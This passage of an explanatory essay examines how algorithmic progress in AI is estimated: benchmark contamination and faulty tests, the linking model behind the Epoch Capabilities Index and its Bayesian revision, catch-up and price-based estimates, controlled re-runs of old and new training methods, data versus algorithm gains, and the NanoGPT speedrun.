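This practice saves compute on the test in question, so it would appear as algorithmic progress in a trend of the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score. But the older models could catch up with a little extra training, which suggests that the newer ones were not much more capable in general. Removing test questions from the training data would not solve the problem.

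Scores on benchmarks for fixing software or operating a computer also depend on a program around the model, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, shows it the results and controls when it can try again. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. So can more inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems if the evaluator allows it to write more. Training compute does not include any of this, so a trend based on training compute does not account for the extra computation behind gains from longer reasoning.

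Faulty questions limit the top score. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. These errors matter little when models score 40%, but they can hide most of the difference between two very strong models.

SWE-bench Verified had several of these problems at once. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs tests on the code the model writes. It was one of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on it. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The net error in a given score is unknown because seeing tasks in training raises scores while faulty tests lower them.

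A retired benchmark still has some use in a long series because its old results can be used to compare the models of its time. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks in the organisation's combined index. It also lists an old and a revised version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath separately. This is a good way to handle corrections because scores from before and after a correction don't have to be treated as equivalent.

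### One scale for many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to put all these results on a single scale. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called a sigmoid, rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point, and it is steeper for a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions. The formula closely resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, but it uses whole-benchmark scores instead of individual answers.

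Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the available scores. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend in capability over time comes from the scores.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year.

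### Three models and two benchmarks

An invented example shows how the method compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 73% | 4 |

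The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4.

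Without the middle model, the remaining scores are 50% on one test and 73% on another, and no model has taken both tests. The new model is 4 units better than the old one if the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3, but 1 unit worse if its difficulty is −2. Both possibilities fit the scores perfectly. Ho and colleagues' fit would still return an answer because it includes a mild penalty that keeps the estimates from growing too large, but that answer would come from the penalty, not the data.

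Two benchmarks are only weakly connected if they share a single model. If a more favourable prompt had raised the middle model's easy score from 88% to 92%, its estimated capability would be 2.4, and the estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and the new model's capability would also rise by 0.4. An error in one score would thus make all later progress look larger. The same four-point error would matter less near 50%, where the curve is steepest.

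The example also had to assume the slopes. Three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes make seven unknowns, and fixing the zero and the unit leaves five. The example has only four scores, two of them from the middle model, so it can't determine all five. This is why Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their fit estimated 253 unknowns from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown.

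### How well the linking model works

The fitted formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. The capability trend is also fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, the median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. One number can't describe a model that is strong at code and weak at images, so the model's estimated capability depends partly on which benchmarks it was run on.

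The linking model also combines scores produced by different procedures. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, using a consistent procedure. The other scores came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. When a model had results from several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. This is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it favours models that were tested more often. If a model's results scatter around 60% with a typical error of 3 points, the best of five will average about 63.5%.

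Ho and colleagues checked whether developers had inflated the results by tuning their models for particular tests or by reporting only good scores. They took benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared the ones major developers had quoted with the rest. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the quoted set. The researchers call this a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similar differences, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. That is reassuring, but a test with nine quoted benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. It could also miss training that raises scores on both sets, such as general practice on multiple-choice questions.

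### From capability to compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute.

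They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, which avoids much of the selection bias in comparisons between developers. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, which means it halved every 4.6 months.

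The choice of Llama generation makes a large difference:

| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The estimates across the three generations range from no progress to a 50-fold gain per year. Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in it changes the estimate greatly. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the central estimates would be four- to fivefold a year, not far above the threefold gain that an eight-month halving time implies.

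Other calculations in the same paper don't narrow the range much. When Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from all models with known compute, the gain fell to 2.7-fold. They expected a low figure, because this approach attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and date together gave about 20-fold, but such regressions often have trouble separating the two effects.

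They also looked directly for later models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less compute. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but estimates for individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. A single chance comparison can dominate such a calculation. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to $5^{12}$, or more than 240 million-fold. The difference is much more likely to mean that one developer used its compute less efficiently than the other.

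### False alarms in a search for faster progress

A joined series might also reveal a sudden speed-up, for example if AI systems began to do much of the research. To test this, Ho and colleagues generated artificial scores in which capabilities improved faster after a certain date. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities and counted it as a speed-up if the slope at least doubled after the bend. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

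However, the method raised many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst initially puts the chance of a real speed-up at one in five, and the method never misses one, the chance after an alarm is still only about 40%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

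On the real data, the method estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the threshold. Epoch AI later reported a similar change on its index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on that index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Several sources of evidence suggest faster improvement, though they rely on overlapping data. Faster improvement in capability may not reflect faster algorithmic progress, because developers were also spending more on compute.

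Claims of this kind also face a more basic objection. The claim that progress doubled compares the distance models covered in one year with the distance they covered in another, so it needs a measure with units of equal size, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has such units.

The units of the linking model's scale come from the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the sigmoid. The data therefore provide little reason to prefer either shape, although the two could space the models differently. This matters less for estimates that compare the compute of equally capable models, because stretching one part of the scale would not change which models are equal. It would change $k$, however,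 so the sixfold estimate depends more on the choice of curve than the direct comparisons do.

### The Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the linked scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry changed how it is calculated. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models.

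The error bars in the original paper were hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse and drew the bar to that point. They chose the 5% threshold themselves, so the bar had no particular probability of containing the true value. The index later had 90% confidence intervals, such as 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These intervals overlap, but readers can't tell from the overlap alone how likely it is that o3 is the better model.

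A Bayesian model starts with a broad range of possible values for every unknown and uses the data to work out how probable each combination of values is. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's published score is now the average over those combinations, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, Epoch AI can count how often one is ahead of the other across the combinations. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

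The probability that one model is more capable than another can be high even if their intervals overlap. If the benchmarks used to test both models are harder than the index's estimates, both models' scores are too low, but their order stays the same. The combined calculation accounts for this shared uncertainty, which a reader can't do by comparing two separate intervals.

The new method also estimates a different amount of noise for each benchmark. If the expected score is $\mu$ and the benchmark's noise at a score of 50% is $\sigma_b$, then the typical error is

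$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The error in the score becomes smaller near 0% and 100%, but the curve becomes flat there even faster. Dividing the error by the slope of the curve, $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$, gives the approximate uncertainty in capability from a single score:

$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

The table applies this to two slopes that Epoch AI gives as examples, 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 0.08 for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Both calculations use an assumed $\sigma_b$ of ten percentage points.

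| Expected score | Uncertainty in ECI points, slope 0.21 | Uncertainty in ECI points, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 11 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 25 |

A score of 99% is thus about one-fifth as precise a measure of capability as a score of 50%. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but it keeps all the scores of any model that qualifies.

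Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. It mainly changed how Epoch AI expresses uncertainty, and the intervals leave out some kinds of uncertainty. The two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Estimating noise for each benchmark helps with random differences in procedure. But if developers increasingly train their models on the format of the tests, scores rise together, and the index cannot distinguish this from greater capability.

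The statistical distribution behind the new method can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before the fit. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the curve reaches 99.9% at 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.99% at 44 points. Changing a model's recorded score from 99.9% to 99.99% would therefore move the model by 11 points if that were its only result.

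A model's other scores and the allowance for noise will make the real effect much smaller. Still, small differences matter at the top of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that lead is about four months of progress.

### Catching up with earlier models

Two studies from late 2025 measured different things, and their estimates are so far apart that they seem to contradict each other. In December, Aaron Scher estimated that the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which means it halves every two to three months. In November, *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which means the compute they need halves about every seven and a half months.

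Scher estimated catch-up progress by fitting lines to the training compute of later models that matched an earlier model's capability score. Ho and colleagues took this approach with Megatron-LM, using perplexity instead.

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the later developer can learn from the earlier model, for example by distilling it into a smaller one. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the original BERT with 3% of its training compute. Making DistilBERT required first training BERT or a similar model, and the 33-fold gain in efficiency appears only if that earlier compute is left out.

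Training a smaller model on synthetic data generated by a larger one has the same effect. Catch-up estimates therefore help predict how soon a small developer could copy an existing capability, but they are a poor guide to how much compute the leading developer will save on its next model.

The lines also rest on few models. Ho reports that one line implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year, and he trusts the median of many lines more than any single line. He reports that Scher's analysis gave a median of 16-fold, and that Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

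### The falling price of a given score

Gundlach and colleagues collected the prices that companies charge to run models and calculated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed over time. That cost fell about 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Algorithms are only one reason prices fall. Chips also become cheaper, and companies cut their profit margins when competitors appear. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can host, so their prices should be closer to the cost of running them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year that they attribute to algorithms.

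The price-based estimate applies to the compute a model uses to answer questions, while a halving time applies to the compute used to train it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters, $N$, and trains on four times as many tokens, $D$, and the new model is as good as the old one. Each token costs about half as much to generate, so the price-based estimate shows a twofold gain. But training compute, which is about $6ND$, has doubled, so an estimate based on it shows a loss.

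Reasoning models create the opposite difference. They can reach a high score with relatively little training compute, but they produce many more tokens per answer, which makes each answer more expensive. Unlike a catch-up estimate, a price-based estimate includes that cost. The threefold result therefore doesn't confirm the roughly threefold gain implied by the eight-month halving time, nor does Scher's result refute it.

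### Ho's 2026 survey of estimates

In his essay, Ho collected the available estimates of algorithmic progress. He included Scher's figure, those from his own two papers, and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker from their work on how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
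| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around his guess of 20 |

Scher's range is an 80% interval, the direct comparison's has only a lowest and a highest result, and the others are based on 95% intervals. (For the main method, the 2025 paper itself gives 1 as the lower end.) Ho describes the error bars in his chart as running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The compute needed would halve in more than seven years at the lower end and in about six weeks at the upper end.

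Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is faster than most estimates based on statistical models, partly because it includes post-training, which those estimates capture poorly. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on post-training. If pretraining and post-training each became three times as efficient, and the two gains multiplied, the total gain would be ninefold. Anthropic has given a threefold yearly figure for post-training, but called it an informal estimate and offered no reasoning. Ho also lists a separate estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about tenfold on science and mathematics tests.

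Ho acknowledges that the number has little support and writes that his estimate might change from day to day. He also questions what it implies. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. He finds this hard to believe because both models are transformers and their designs are not very different.

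Ho sees two possible explanations for such a large gain. The effect of some innovations depends on scale, and training data has improved. GPT-2 was trained on fairly raw web pages, while later developers filtered their text carefully, chose the mixture to suit the tasks they cared about, and added synthetic examples. He thinks both matter but is not convinced that together they explain a millionfold gain.

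For forecasting, the width of his interval matters more than its centre. If efficiency doubles each year, matching a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today would take about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in three years. If it grows 50-fold each year, it would take $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

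## Re-running old and new methods under the same conditions

Nearly all the estimates so far rely on models that different groups built for their own purposes. A researcher can instead use an old method and a new one to train models from scratch, with the same text, tokeniser and tests. One program then calculates every loss, which removes differences in text preparation, units and stride. Paloma's rules bring the same consistency to the testing of new models. The researcher also decides how much compute each model gets, which avoids the selection bias Whitfill described. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a chosen loss, divided by the compute the new one needs.

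### A 44-fold gain in image classification

The early precedent for this approach comes from image classification. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used public code to retrain networks from 2012 onwards on ImageNet. They counted the training operations each network needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which gives the 16-month halving time mentioned earlier.

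Retraining also shows where the savings came from. EfficientNet, the 2019 network behind the 44-fold figure, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so it used 4.3 times less computation overall.

Small choices still affect the result. With the standard settings, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, when the training program cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out that cut for every network except AlexNet. This often made the measured efficiency two to four times higher, with little effect on final accuracy. They also note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

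Other choices make the gain look too small. Hernandez and Brown believe their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the original, and they did little to tune the newer networks for such an easy target. EfficientNet's inventors supplied the training compute behind the 44-fold figure, so that figure is not strictly a re-run. Among the networks Hernandez and Brown trained themselves, the largest gain was 25-fold.

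### Old and new language models on the same text

Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran similar experiments with language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained every model on C4, a large collection of web text, with GPT-2's tokeniser, and tested it on the same 500,000 tokens. They compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM based on Melis and colleagues' recipe.

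They first changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a perplexity of about 200, which is very poor, but it was the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GELU) | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
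| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying these separate gains overstates the combined gain. The modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one and 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 1.33 and 7.9 times as efficient, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of each design suit one another, so replacing a single one does more harm than replacing them all.

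The second shortfall mostly repeats the first, because the 21.7 includes the same 3.55. Its size also depends on how the models are compared. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to 3.55. Multiplying published gains probably overstates combined progress, but these experiments don't show by how much.

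### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They took 1.9 as the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and fitted the rest as a power of training compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If a transformer with compute $C$ matches an LSTM, the gain in efficiency is proportional to

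$$C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

where $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_L$ are the two exponents. Ten times as much compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. At a loss of 5.3 the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a loss of 4.4 it was 29 times as efficient. (Some commentary from 2026, including Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, quotes older figures of 6.3 and 26.)

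An improvement like this is scale-dependent, because its value changes with the amount of compute. If two methods have the same exponent, the gain is the same at every scale. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues consider close enough to 0.093 to treat the later improvements as independent of scale. If both estimates were exact, though, the value of those improvements would double over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

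Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation. Under the published fit, an LSTM needs about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about $10^{17}$ FLOP, or roughly an eighth of that amount.

### Extending the lines to 2023

To explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute they associate with notable models in 2023. They arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. It has three parts:

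| Source of the gain | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | experiments, extrapolated |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7-fold | calculation from published scaling laws |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | experiments and a literature estimate |

The second part comes from the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while Hoffmann's gives one with about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. If Hoffmann's formula for the loss is right, a model that follows Hoffmann's rule can reach the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. This estimate of the gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

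The third part includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from earlier research because these models are hard to test at small scale.

The first two parts, which account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, depend on scale, so a small developer would have gained much less from the same innovations. At the scale of the single-component experiments, the total stays below 100-fold even with generous allowances for better data and tokenisers.

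### Objections to the extrapolation

Ho gives these results considerable weight but objects that the researchers extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If a transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is over a thousand times as efficient, an LSTM needs more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to match it, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. Nobody knows whether the straight-line trend continues that far.

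A small error in the slope would greatly change the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their fitted exponents have confidence intervals of at most ±0.001, but these do not include errors from poor tuning or the shape of the curve.

The LSTM's exponent is probably the least certain part of the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate at many sizes, found that one layer worked better than two, and removed dropout because it made the loss worse. They acknowledge that a fuller search of the settings might improve how LSTMs scale, and that they had little earlier research to guide them. During training, they also adjusted the LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer had windows of 128 tokens. A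 longer span might have helped the LSTM, but longer windows might have helped the transformer more, since it can directly access distant tokens.

Some readers of Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the experiments cover only a handful of innovations. One listed newer optimisers, attention methods and training schedules from models such as DeepSeek-V3. A co-author replied that the paper was meant to explain the period from 2012 to 2023, and most of those innovations came later. This answers the objection for the 22,000-fold figure, but it means the experiments provide little evidence about recent progress. They also leave out post-training.

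### The remaining 6.5-fold gap

The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold one. Inconsistent old scores, which the new experiments avoid, may not explain the gap, because the two estimates also differ in other ways that could easily account for it.

The 3,360-fold figure leaves out better training data and tokenisers because Gundlach and colleagues consider their estimates for these, up to 3-fold and 1.68-fold, too uncertain to include. Together they would make a fivefold difference. The range of 485 to 35,860 is also wide enough to remove the gap or make it much larger, and the pooled interval of Ho and colleagues is even wider.

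The periods also differ slightly. Ho and colleagues calculated their gain for the nine years from 2014, while Gundlach and colleagues compare it with progress since 2012. Over eleven years, a halving time of 7.5 months would imply a gain of about 200,000-fold, and the gap would be about 60-fold.

Drift in the old scores could explain part of the gap, but these experiments don't measure it because they don't use the old evaluation procedures. Measuring it would require retraining the old and new models and scoring each with both the old and new procedures.

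### The choice of reference model

It is difficult to give a single rate of progress when a method's advantage can depend on scale. If developers kept training mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, with 4.1 times as much compute each year, the models' advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Their advantage over ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, would stay at twofold. The table starts from a hypothetical 1,000-fold advantage over LSTMs.

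| Year | Compute relative to the first year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1,630-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 17 | 2,660-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 69 | 4,330-fold | 2-fold |

In this example, nobody invents anything during the four years. The gain over LSTMs grows only because the models get larger, although an LSTM does need more and more extra compute to match them. A forecaster who took 63% as the yearly rate of invention would expect that rate to continue even if compute stopped growing, but it would fall to zero.

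Byrnes argues that the eight-month estimate makes this mistake. A reader replied that it doesn't necessarily do so, because the dataset has models of different sizes from each period after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress.

The reply is right in principle, but Ho and colleagues' preferred formula can't represent an advantage that grows with scale, because it gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. Date and compute are also hard to separate in their data. A version of the formula with separate exponents for transformers predicted slightly better, which is mild evidence for the kind of difference that Gundlach and colleagues found.

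### Better data or better algorithms

All the models in these experiments learned from the same web text, so the results cannot show how much the models would have gained from better text. Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data improvements account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Part of the argument is that companies spend billions of dollars on training data. This spending is good evidence that developers find data valuable, but we can't infer from it how much compute the data saves.

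Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this more directly. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Every model had the same tokeniser and context length.

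Loss on a fixed text would favour whichever collection resembled that text most, so the researchers compared models trained on each collection by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data brought a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains.

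Once again, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved results 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while the separate gains multiply to 44-fold. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of improvement largely independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the much smaller joint gain suggests that the two improvements overlap when expressed as compute, or that scores rise unevenly with compute.

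The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText even though it is a more varied collection. Patel and Han think its patents, program code and medical papers did little to help with ordinary English multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might have given a very different ranking.

Filtering may also help small models most, because they have little capacity for useless text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, in which most historical web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. The same study reported a tenfold gain for the new collection it introduced, so the result may depend as much on which collections are compared as on the scale.

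Better data is also hard to separate from better use of data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) discusses Andrej Karpathy's re-creation of the smallest GPT-2, which matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens. The original may have processed about 100 billion, but OpenAI probably repeated a much smaller collection of text many times. Gundlach thinks data quality alone brought perhaps a 2- to 4-fold gain, and that much of the rest came from having more text and repeating it less.

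The evidence that better data greatly improves benchmark scores is fairly strong at small scale. It is less relevant to the eight-month estimate, because a filter that finds good educational pages may do little to help a model predict 1989 newspaper text.

### Training speed competitions

Public competitions come close to continuously re-running old and new methods under the same conditions. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible. Under the rules in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants cannot change the sequence of training or test tokens, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

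The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes in early 2025, while the number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026. It warns that the list of records shows only the ideas that worked.

The organisers handle changes in procedure better than the published literature does. When they changed the timing rules in early 2025, they timed the existing record again, and its time rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds. A newer version of the training software raised it to 180.8 seconds. Later contestants had to beat the new time, so the change in procedure did not count as progress or decline. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives these times in its list of records.

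The rules allow some drift. They permit any context length in the test, and the changes behind two 2025 records included wider attention windows for the test text. The rules also exclude some real improvements. One contestant got a faster time using a tokeniser with a vocabulary nearly half the size, but the time did not count because the tokeniser changed the tokens.

Gundlach used the competition to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. He found a total gain of roughly 30-fold and spread it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.61-fold a year. Almost all of the gain came from needing fewer operations. Using the chips more efficiently contributed only about 1.1-fold, though the baseline software was already highly optimised.

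This rate is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that his earlier experiments imply for models of about $10^{18}$ FLOP, but the two estimates differ for 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover. Over that period, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. The speedrun rate also depends on counting from 2019. Contestants made the 30-fold gain in less than two years, so counting from the start of the competition would give nearly sevenfold a year. Gundlach's choice of 2019 is reasonable, because the baseline resembles GPT-2 and contestants could use ideas that others had discovered since then. But the baseline was also a well-written 2024 program, so neither starting year is quite right.

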